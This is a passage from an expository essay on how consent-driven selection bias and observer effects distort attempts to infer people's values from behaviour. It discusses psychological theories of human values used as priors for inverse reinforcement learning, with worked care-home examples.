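Medical researchers can sometimes study this bias more directly, because hospitals already hold records on patients who didn't consent. In the best-known case, a Canadian stroke registry, Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) reported in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* that 39.3% of eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 50.6% in the second. Of the enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. Depending on which enrolment rate is used, these figures imply that about 14% to 16% of all eligible patients died, so a study of enrolled patients alone would have underestimated the death rate by more than half.

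Such a gap can arise from deaths as well as refusals, since a patient who dies within hours can't sign a consent form. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports that seeking consent also took a quarter of the budget. The registry later stopped asking for written consent and used records without names instead.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies in which 66.9% of 161,604 eligible patients consented. People who took part differed from those who didn't in age, sex, race, income, education and health, but the differences varied in size and direction. Participants were in worse health than non-participants in two of the studies and less disabled in two, so people who consent aren't always healthier, despite what the stroke registry might suggest.

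Newer studies also point in opposite directions. At a veterans' hospital in North Carolina, researchers had permission to read the records of every man having a first prostate biopsy. They also asked the men to join a separate study that involved giving blood and answering questionnaires, and 56% gave written consent. In *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) report that the biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who didn't. Adjusting for age, test results and other recorded differences widened the gap. But some men may have been refusing the blood draw or the questionnaires rather than the use of their records.

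A hospital in Geneva wrote to 44,819 former patients to ask whether researchers could use their data, and 23% signed the consent form. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) reports that those who signed were in worse health than those who didn't reply, with 25% having a moderate number of serious illnesses compared with 17%. Correcting the Geneva data on the assumption that volunteers are healthier than average would have shifted it in the wrong direction.

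Only 6% of the Geneva patients actively refused, while 64% received the letter and never answered. Some may have lost it or been unable to read it, so we can't assume that everyone missing from a sample made a choice about privacy. The hospital's data-protection policy prevented Bosmani and colleagues from studying the patients who did.

Asking for consent can also remove a group altogether. In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) reanalysed their study of women with breast cancer. They had first read the women's medical records without consent and later asked the women to complete a questionnaire. The data from those who consented included no one whose cancer was already locally advanced or had spread when she first saw a doctor. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the sample has no members of that group to weight.

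### People who never get to choose

Some people are missing from the sample because someone else decided for them. In three of the studies that Kho and colleagues reviewed, researchers needed a doctor's approval before they could approach a patient. A doctor who withholds approval may want to spare a frail patient the trouble, but that patient might have liked to help.

Representatives can also keep people out of a sample. In a Dutch study of 2,706 adults with intellectual disabilities, representatives usually decided whether researchers could examine the adults' records and screen their sight and hearing. The review *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna et al., 2023) reports that 61.3% of the adults took part. The researchers received replies about 98% of them, so most of the others were missing because someone had decided against taking part. Across all the reviewed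 studies that required active consent, representatives agreed almost as often as people deciding for themselves (82% against 85%). But nearly all these representatives were parents of young children, and the representatives of disabled adults may decide differently.

Protective rules vary from place to place. Kho and colleagues describe a study of children's medical charts in which some of the 34 ethics boards required no consent while others required written consent. Four hospitals didn't take part because of obstacles the investigators expected. Whether a child's record entered the study therefore depended partly on which hospital treated the child. The Mental Capacity Act has a similar effect when it keeps people with dementia out of a general dataset.

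Reported participation rates can hide these exclusions. Suppose a care home has 50 residents, of whom 20 can consent for themselves. The manager decides that 10 of the other 30 are too frail to take part. Of the 20 who can consent, 18 agree, and representatives agree on behalf of 12 of the 20 remaining residents who can't. The researchers can truthfully say that 75% of the people they asked about took part (30 of 40), but only 60% of the residents did (30 of 50). People who can consent for themselves are also overrepresented, making up 60% of the sample but 40% of the home.

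Language can also exclude people. Among the Geneva patients who either signed the consent form or didn't reply, 29% of French speakers signed, compared with only 15% of patients who had no translation in their language. Of the patients with dementia, 20% signed, compared with 27% of those without.

### Behaving differently in front of an observer

People who are asked for consent also learn that someone will be watching, which may change how they act. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies a person who cares about both what she chooses and what her choice reveals. In one version of the model, an option's value is how much she likes it minus a penalty for each preference that choosing it would reveal.

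Suppose eating alone is worth 3 to the resident and eating in company is worth 2. The logit formula, with c set to 1, gives a 73% chance that she eats alone when nobody is watching. If she doesn't want to seem unfriendly on camera, and this takes 2 off the value of eating alone, then eating alone is worth only 1. The chance that she eats alone falls to 27%, and the observer concludes that she prefers to eat in company.

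Cummings and colleagues prove that the general problem is much worse than this. If we assume only that she prefers to reveal less, and that what she reveals doesn't affect how she ranks the options themselves, then any behaviour fits any ranking of the options, even if the observer decides which options to offer her. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, with a concern for privacy in place of an irrational planner. The model with fixed penalties is more restrictive, so choices can contradict it, but anyone who uses it has to justify the assumption that her penalties take that form.

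This theorem shows what is possible but doesn't measure how much people really change. Experiments suggest that the effect can be large for behaviour that others approve of. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters in a hospital and found that staff used hand-cleaning dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. But McCambridge and colleagues (2014) reviewed 19 studies of how taking part in research affects behaviour and concluded that little is known with confidence about when such effects occur or how large they are. We can't use the hand-cleaning result to estimate how much a camera changes where someone eats.

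People who know they are being observed probably move towards what they think the observer approves of. Lucock and colleagues' residents, for example, held back because they didn't want to seem greedy. More recordings of the same kind would not average out such a bias. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* describes how some researchers use this problem as an argument against telling participants what a study is about. Secret observation would avoid the problem, but it would deceive people who might have refused to take part.

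### Making it easier to agree

The least controversial remedy is to remove obstacles unrelated to people's values, for example by translating forms, explaining them aloud and sending reminders. In the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, about 86% of people agreed when asked aloud, mostly by telephone, compared with 57% when asked by post. Based on the review's figures for individual postal studies, the rate was 61% in those that sent reminders and 53% in those that didn't. These were different studies of different people, so the way people were asked may explain only part of the gaps. Spoken requests also take staff time, and people may find it harder to refuse a request from a nurse than one in a letter.

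In supported consent, someone explains the study with pictures or a demonstration, checks what the person has understood and helps her express a decision. A resident who can't follow a four-page form may well understand what a camera records if a carer shows her a film of her own supper. This can include people whom a form would exclude, but it takes several visits. The helper may also influence the decision, so a carer who thinks the study is a nuisance shouldn't be the only person to explain it.

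Researchers can also change what they ask for. *Willingness to participate in passive mobile data collection* asked 1,947 German smartphone owners about hypothetical studies. Payment strongly influenced their willingness to take part, and the sponsor, the length of the study and the option to switch off the app also mattered. An off switch may attract privacy-minded people, but they will probably use it during the moments they consider most private, so bias from missing hours would replace some of the bias from missing people.

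### Counting silence as agreement

Under an opt-out procedure, researchers include everyone who doesn't object. An Australian experiment randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to one of two letters about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Participation was 21% when mothers had to opt in and 95.6% when they were included unless they opted out. The mothers who opted in tended to be older, richer and better educated than those who didn't. Researchers detected no such differences in the opt-out group.

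Because the trial was randomised, this is strong evidence that the consent procedure determines who takes part. It also shows that a failure to reply says little about what a person wants, since about three-quarters of these mothers would have been included or excluded depending on the letter they received. In a British trial involving patients with angina, the opt-out procedure had a smaller effect, raising attendance at a clinic from 38% to 50%, but it recruited patients in poorer health than the opt-in procedure did.

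A larger sample isn't always more representative. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their data, varying the default and the range of prices offered. People asked for 14% to 22% less when sharing was the default, and 37% to 53% less when prices ranged from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100. But the lower price range also raised the share who refused to share at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%.

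People who asked for less money for their data were generally younger, poorer and less educated, and the way of asking also influenced them more. A company that chose the method that collected the most data could therefore over-represent them even more. Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculate that switching to the least biased method would, on average, cut the bias by 46.5% and the amount of data by only 7.7%.

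An opt-out procedure needs safeguards, such as a clear notice, an easy way to object, independent oversight and strict limits on who sees the data. The public is divided even with these safeguards. In discussion groups described in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, everyone said they would let researchers read their medical records if asked. They split equally over whether researchers could read them without asking, though they understood why a low response rate might distort the results.

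The case for opt-out consent is much weaker in research on values than in medical research, because hospitals already hold medical records, while filming people at supper creates a record that would not otherwise exist. Researchers who filmed everyone who didn't object might learn how privacy-minded people live, but only by disregarding the privacy that many of those people care about most.

### Longer recordings and data that stay on the phone

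People may stop performing for a camera after a few weeks, so researchers can record for longer and discard the early recordings. But longer studies lose more people. Although 93% of the Newark parolees agreed to take part, only 63% were still in the study after 12 weeks. *Getting it Right* (2018) found that people who did voluntary work were more likely to stay in a Danish survey panel, so the panel's estimates of how many Danes do voluntary work became increasingly too high. Longer recording may similarly leave researchers with the participants who were comfortable on camera from the start.

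Another remedy is to analyse the recording on the participant's own device, which then sends only a summary. The resident's tablet might report that she ate alone on 8 of 10 noisy evenings and delete the film. The device can also add noise to protect her further. Suppose each participant's device has a 50% chance of reporting truthfully whether its owner prefers to eat alone, and otherwise says yes or no at random. If 40% of people really do, the expected share of yes reports is

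0.25 + 0.5 × 40% = 45%

Researchers can reverse the calculation to recover the 40%, but nobody can be sure what any single report means. The researchers need about four times as many participants for the same precision, and they can't go back to the film to check a surprising result. The method reduces the bias only if privacy-minded people believe the promise, which is hard for someone who can't inspect the software.

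### How far could the missing people change the result?

When these remedies fail, researchers can still calculate the lowest and highest values the true share could take. In the example at the start, 500 of 1,000 people agreed, and 190 of them, or 38%, like to eat alone. If none of the other 500 do, the true share is 190/1,000 = 19%. If all of them do, it is 690/1,000 = 69%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting such worst-case bounds, which require no assumptions about why people refused.

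The width of the range equals the share of people missing. It would be 4.4 percentage points for the Australian mothers in the opt-out group and 85.5 for the German phone study. Even in the invented example, the range is too wide to show whether most people prefer to eat alone or in company, but the 38% figure on its own would have suggested the wrong answer without showing any uncertainty.

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the missing people differ from the sample. If the limit is 20 percentage points, between 18% and 58% of the missing people like to eat alone, and the range for everyone becomes 28% to 48%. But in this example 62% of the missing people do, so the narrower range excludes the true figure of 50%, and the researchers couldn't have detected the error from the sample.

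A safer way is to ask people who refuse for less information. Suppose 200 of the 500 people who refuse to let anyone record their meals will still answer one anonymous question, and 110 of them say they prefer to eat alone. If their answers are accurate, the researchers now know of 300 people who prefer to eat alone and 400 who don't, which narrows the possible share who do to between 30% and 60%. Kho and colleagues similarly recommend collecting a few basic facts about everyone eligible, where the law allows it, and comparing participants with the rest early enough to change recruitment.

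Researchers should also calculate the range separately for each group. If 45 of a home's 50 residents take part and the other 5 are the only ones with advanced dementia, the range for the whole home is 10 percentage points wide. For residents with advanced dementia, it runs from 0% to 100%.

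## What can general accounts of human nature add?

People with advanced dementia almost certainly don't want to be cold or in pain, because hardly anyone does. We can infer this even if none of them take part in a study. General accounts of human nature try to make this kind of knowledge explicit, so that researchers can use it where they have few observations.

Even years of observation reveal only a small part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but this has never happened, so no record of his behaviour shows this preference.

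The problem is worse if researchers record preferences without the reasons for them, as Sotala illustrates with American law. Landowners traditionally controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height, so every long flight would have trespassed on countless properties. Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that landowners wanted to control the air above their land couldn't have predicted whether they would mind aeroplanes, but someone who knew they wanted that control so they could farm and build could have made a good guess.

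### Schwartz's basic values

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists ten values that he believes people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together and opposite ones, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. If he is right, how much someone cares about one value is evidence about how much they care about the others.

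Researchers measure these values with questionnaires. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes a version in which participants read 57 statements about an imaginary person of their own sex, such as "It is important to her to care for nature". They rate how much they resemble that person from 1 to 6.

According to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), evidence from 82 countries supports the theory. Individuals rank the values very differently, but most groups have similar average rankings. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found less agreement about the importance of some values, such as pleasure. A typical ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone we know nothing about, but a poor substitute for observing that person.

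Schwartz later divided the circle into 19 narrower values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch) tested these with 53,472 people, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants.

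Other results are less favourable to Schwartz's list. The European Social Survey uses a shorter questionnaire with 21 statements, and researchers could separate only seven values in its data, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. Even for those seven, comparing country averages may not be meaningful, because people in different countries who care equally about something may answer differently. So we have better grounds for using Schwartz's list to decide what to look for than for using a country's average scores to predict what its people want.

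### Moral foundations and cooperation

Some theories cover only moral values. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, originally listed five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object that the theory does not separately list helping relatives, returning favours, bravery or property. They also doubt that purity is a moral domain of its own, because it has no clear connection to cooperation.

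Curry and colleagues argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two people who both want the same piece of land can avoid a fight by leaving it to whoever had it first. From such problems, the researchers derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predict people everywhere will consider good. To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and related subjects from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 cases in which a paragraph showed whether people in a society approved or disapproved of one of the seven behaviours.

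| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and taking revenge | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 |

People approved of the behaviour in 961 of the 962 cases. In the exception, the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. This is strong evidence against the view that morality varies without limit. However, adding up the table gives evidence for only 264 of the 420 possible combinations of society and behaviour (63%). The anthropologists may not have written about the rest. The coding also made approval easy to find, because just mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted. The three coders agreed poorly about fairness before they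 discussed their disagreements.

The study appeared with comments from other researchers. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting strangers, which a theory of cooperation may not explain. Curry and colleagues replied that whether people condemn hitting depends on its effect on cooperation, which is why they condemn assault, for example, but accept self-defence. They conceded that nobody yet understands sexual morality well. The philosopher David Wong argued for including purity, because some people condemn certain sexual acts even when they affect no one else. He also asked whether the seven behaviours leave room for autonomy, which matters a great deal in a care home.

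The study records what people praise, which may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, most people in a society that admires bravery may prefer to avoid danger themselves.

### Needs and mammals

Accounts of basic needs are based on what people require rather than what they approve of. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, for example, argue that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. Nussbaum's list of capabilities is similar, but it concerns the opportunities a just society owes people. Neither can simply be treated as a list of preferences, because people may need something without wanting it.

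Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look to the brain for what people's values have in common. They suggest that human values combine human thinking, several thousand years of culture, and what we share with other mammals. For the shared part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain, which vary less between species than the cortex does.

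This account is better suited to studying people who can't speak, because it doesn't rely on questionnaires. An infant who screams when her mother leaves the room is showing what Panksepp calls panic, as a puppy would. But it is the least precise of the accounts. We can know that mammals share a capacity for fear without knowing whether a resident is more afraid of falling or of being alone. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they leave out controversies in neuroscience. They suggest a test for when the methods exist: inferring values separately from videos of humans and of other mammals, then comparing the results.

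### Theory as a list of features

If the care-home observer records only noise and company, the reward function learned for the resident can include only those two things. An observer using Schwartz's list might also record whether she chose her own seat (self-direction) and whether anyone said grace (tradition). An observer using Panksepp's might also record whether she had just said goodbye to a visitor.

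A theory can also distinguish between preferences that look the same. *The heterogeneity of human value types*, a forum post about aligning AI with human values, points out that standard utility theory treats a taste for one flavour of jelly bean in the same way as a Muslim's refusal to eat pork. People readily trade tastes against other things, but many refuse to trade religious commitments at all. Suppose two residents always leave the ham on their plates, one because she finds it too salty and the other because of her religion. Their records are identical, but if the kitchen buys a less salty ham, only the first resident is likely to eat it. Knowing that a preference is religious also helps to predict the person's other food choices, though probably not their taste in films.

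The post also presents an argument against using theory. Given every book, film, purchase and surveillance video ever recorded, a sufficiently powerful program might work out the structure of human values by itself, perhaps better than psychologists have. But we would still need to check its conclusions. The proposal also helps least with people who have left few records, for whom we most need a theory.

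Longer lists also make the weights harder to estimate. Twenty suppers are barely enough to estimate the effect of noise, so they can't determine separate weights for 19 values. An observer who adds features must therefore assume something about how large their weights are likely to be.

### Theory as a prior

In a hierarchical model, a prior pulls each person's estimate towards an expected mean, and the prior's spread determines how strong the pull is. In the earlier example, the mean of 0.8 and spread of 0.5 for the effect of noise came from the other residents' records. A researcher without those records might take both numbers from a theory. None of the accounts above contains such numbers, so someone would have to translate a claim like "people dislike loud surroundings" into a mean of 0.8.

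With a spread of 0.5, the resident's estimate after 20 suppers is 1.07, as before. If the researcher is less confident in the theory and uses a spread of 2, it is

(2.234/1.101 + 0.8/4) / (1/1.101 + 1/4) = 1.92

So noise multiplies her odds of eating alone by about three under one prior and about seven under the other, although her behaviour is the same. Her own record gets 19% of the weight under the narrow prior and 78% under the wide one.

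The table adds two residents whose records also suggest an effect of 2.23. One is ill and often stays in bed, so the observer has a quarter of the information about her that 20 suppers would give. The other has a record of 200 suppers.

| Information about the resident | Estimate with a spread of 0.5 | Estimate with a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of that from 20 suppers | 0.88 | 1.48 |
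| 20 suppers | 1.07 | 1.92 |
| 200 suppers | 1.80 | 2.20 |

The narrow prior almost erases what is unusual about the resident who is ill. For someone nobody has observed, both priors give an estimate of 0.8, which comes entirely from theory. A mistake in the theory also does the most harm to the people with the least data. If the expected mean were 0 instead of 0.8, the narrow prior would lower the estimate by 0.76 for the resident who is ill and by 0.24 for the one with 200 suppers.

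A wide prior also lets chance variation affect the estimates more, so it isn't always better. If residents differ by only 0.5, using a spread of 2 raises the typical error after 20 suppers from 0.45 to 0.83. But if they differ by 2, using a spread of 0.5 raises it from 0.93 to 1.64. In this example, overconfidence adds more error than excessive caution, mostly in the estimates for people far from the mean. Researchers who are unsure of a theory should therefore choose a fairly wide spread and report how the result changes with other spreads.

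### Theory as a standard of error

A theory can also determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. Sotala uses a theory of motivation this way when he suggests that machines should learn what people like rather than what they merely want.

Suppose a care home resident fights off the carers whenever they try to bath her. Two accounts of human nature can agree about everything she does but differ on what her resistance means. If fear is treated as basic, her resistance shows a real preference and the home should find a less frightening way to wash her, whereas if bodily health comes first, she is mistaken about what is good for her.

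More data will reduce the effect of a prior, but not that of a standard of error. In the earlier example, staff brought a tray on some noisy evenings before the resident had decided where to eat. If we count those evenings as choices, the estimated effect of noise is 2.23, and if we exclude them, it is 0.85. Ten times as many evenings with the same pattern would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

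### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes to fill the gaps by inferring one value from another. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes scorpions are dangerous. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid flu and thinks a vaccine would help, we can infer that she wants the vaccine even if she hasn't yet done anything to get it.

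In his formula, the value V of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

His simple version of Impact can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5 to her, being vaccinated is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

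We can apply the formula to a choice the resident has never had. The home is considering sound-absorbing panels. Suppose she believes they would cut the share of noisy evenings from 50% to 10%. If noise makes a supper in company worse by 1.07, the panels are worth 1.07 × 0.4 = 0.43 to her per supper in company. With the wider prior, which gives an estimate of 1.92 for the harm from noise, they are worth 1.92 × 0.4 = 0.77. She should want them on either estimate, unless she dislikes something else about them, such as how they look. This prediction is a gain, because 20 suppers without panels contain no direct evidence about panels.

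Working backwards from behaviour to basic values is harder. De Font-Reaulx objects that if Miriam got the vaccine, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. This is a fair criticism of models that record only the vaccination, but IRL can represent means and ends, as it did when the resident came down early to get the corner table. The deeper difficulty is that the resident's behaviour would fit equally well if the reward came from waiting rather than from getting the table. The table is the likelier goal only if we assume something about what people usually want for its own sake. Value-to-value inference therefore depends on a theory of basic values, so it can't replace one.

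It also requires us to know what the person believes. We could ask Miriam whether she thinks the vaccine works, but we couldn't ask an infant. An infant who knows nothing about scorpions may reach for one with delight. If we use the infant's own beliefs, the formula gives no reason to keep the scorpion away. If we use the true risks instead, it does, but we are then calculating what would be good for the child rather than what the child wants. De Font-Reaulx similarly leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if that person falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless.

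The formula has two further problems. Sotala suggests that people come to value things for their own sake after associating them with past rewards. Someone who saved money all her life to feel secure may keep saving when she has more than she could ever spend, and her present beliefs about what the money will do for her won't explain why. The simple version can also count a benefit twice. If a resident values having a lift and a ramp near her new bedroom only because each gets her to the garden, adding the two impacts could count the garden's value twice. De Font-Reaulx presents this version as a simplification, and he argues for the approach with examples rather than testing it on data. A good test would use people's known values to predict their choices about something unfamiliar, then offer them the choice.

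### Does theory bring the sampling bias back?

Most psychological theories are based on studies of the kind of people who usually take part in research. If researchers use such a theory to infer everyone else's values, they may lose the benefit of recruiting varied participants.

The accounts in this section draw on wider evidence than most psychology does, but that evidence still has gaps. Wang and colleagues' Chinese participants were between 11 and 60 years old, so hardly any were of the usual age for entering a care home. Nobody with advanced dementia can complete a 57-item questionnaire. Curry and colleagues could use only well-documented societies, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and an anthropologist who had lived there for more than a year. They tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs, so some apparent differences between societies come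 from how much anthropologists wrote about them. The anthropologists probably rarely recorded the moral views of people who cannot speak. These people may therefore have contributed least to the theories, even though the theories would affect estimates of their values most.

Researchers can't avoid this by doing without a theory. Estimating each person's values separately amounts to using a prior with an infinite spread, and in the earlier example it made 11 of 50 identical residents appear to enjoy noise. In practice, staff would fill the gaps with their own assumptions about old people. Others can at least criticise a written prior, but its spread should be wider for groups on whom nobody has tested the theory.

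### Are universal values too thin to be useful?

People everywhere may approve of the same things and still disagree about what to do. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly people held each value, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the wider group, and others the wider group before family. Similarly, we can know that the resident values both her sister and her friends without knowing which of them she would rather eat with.

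Even a single value can have competing versions. In their comment on the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared payment. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer, so each favoured the version of fairness that paid them more.

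Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts will disappear once we look at the reasons behind them. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This does happen, but Sarma and Hay give no evidence of how often. Two sisters who both want the home's last room with a garden view would still disagree after explaining their reasons.

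Thin universals are still useful for ruling out absurd explanations, such as the mirror-image resident who hates calm and company but always gets them by mistake. They also help with disasters that have never happened, because we can know that people would want to avoid one without records of how they behave in it. They help much less with the ordinary choices that fill most of a person's day.

### Is what comes naturally good?

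Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, distinguish between values as what people prefer and values as ethical principles that someone can defend with good arguments. Observation can reveal preferences, but it can't justify a principle. For example, people often behave in racist ways, but it doesn't follow that they should. The same applies to evolved norms. If loyalty to one's own group helped our ancestors survive, this may explain why people admire it without showing that they are right to.

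Replacing ordinary people with experts would not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional philosophers' moral intuitions were as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as everyone else's. They instead propose taking principles, such as respect for autonomy, from ethical theory and deriving from each a factual test for a planned action. Observation then shows whether the action passes.

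Suppose a care home plans to lock the garden door whenever it rains. A principle of autonomy might require that the plan not stop anyone from doing something harmless that they want to do. If staff have often seen one resident happily walking in the rain, the plan violates this principle. Her behaviour shows that she wants to walk in the rain, but the principle doesn't come from anyone's behaviour.

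The objection matters little when we use a theory only to predict what people want. A claim that most people fear strangers can improve a prior without implying that they should. The objection becomes serious when we use the theory to correct people. If a care home treated a resident's dislike of her family as a symptom because family loyalty is universal, it would turn a fact about what most people approve of into a rule for her. Kim and colleagues' proposal makes that step visible, but someone still has to choose the principles, and people disagree about those too.

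### What if people have no definite values?

Learning values from behaviour assumes that people have values to discover. Some critics think that a person's "values" are only a convenient way to describe behaviour that depends largely on the situation. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. An observer who saw only the hurried students might conclude that they didn't value helping people.

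The experiment had only 40 students, and it doesn't show that they had no values. They may have cared about both the man and the people waiting for the talk, in which case a model that records whether someone is late could represent the conflict. It would be more troubling if people sometimes make up a preference when asked. Someone who has never thought about whether she prefers tea or coffee at four o'clock may imagine a small cup of one and a large mug of the other, and choose accordingly. If a different question would have led her to imagine them differently, she had no prior preference for the observer to find.

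The number of basic values is also partly a matter of convention. Schwartz has used both 10 and 19, researchers found seven in the European data, and a rival theory groups values into six types. These differences need not count against his theory. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, describes his 19 values as non-discrete parts of a continuous circle, so researchers can divide it in many places. But it would be wrong to conclude that a resident has exactly 19 values or must have a settled weight for each.

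Observers can test how definite a preference is by repeating the choice and changing only things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, the time of day or the carer. If the resident keeps choosing the jigsaw over the crossword, she has a preference in any sense that matters to the staff. If her choice changes with the order, she has no settled preference between the two, though her dislike of pain could still be definite.

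### How data can correct the theory

Researchers can treat a theoretical mean as a first guess. Suppose they start with 0.8 for the effect of noise and think the guess could easily be wrong by 0.5. They then observe 50 residents for 20 evenings each, and the estimates average only 0.2. In the earlier example, individual estimates had a variance of 1.35, so the average of 50 has a variance of 1.35/50 = 0.027. The revised mean is

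(0.2/0.027 + 0.8/0.25) / (1/0.027 + 1/0.25) = 0.26

The data now have 90% of the weight, so the original guess hardly matters. The residents' estimates can also correct the spread, because they show how much people really differ.

The researchers should also check the theory's predictions. They could fit the model to the first ten evenings with a narrow prior and then a wide one, and see which version better predicts the next ten. They should do this separately for different groups, since a prior that works well on average may work badly for people with hearing aids. They should also record behaviour that doesn't fit any listed feature, because a model can't learn the weight of a feature it doesn't contain.

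A mistaken guess takes longest to correct for the people whom researchers observe least. Suppose only three of the residents have advanced dementia, and the researchers want a separate mean for them. If these three estimates also average 0.2, the revised mean is 0.59, and the original guess still has 64% of the weight. Fifty more evenings, shared among the three, would reduce that weight to 53%. Spending the same evenings with the other 47 residents would hardly change anything.
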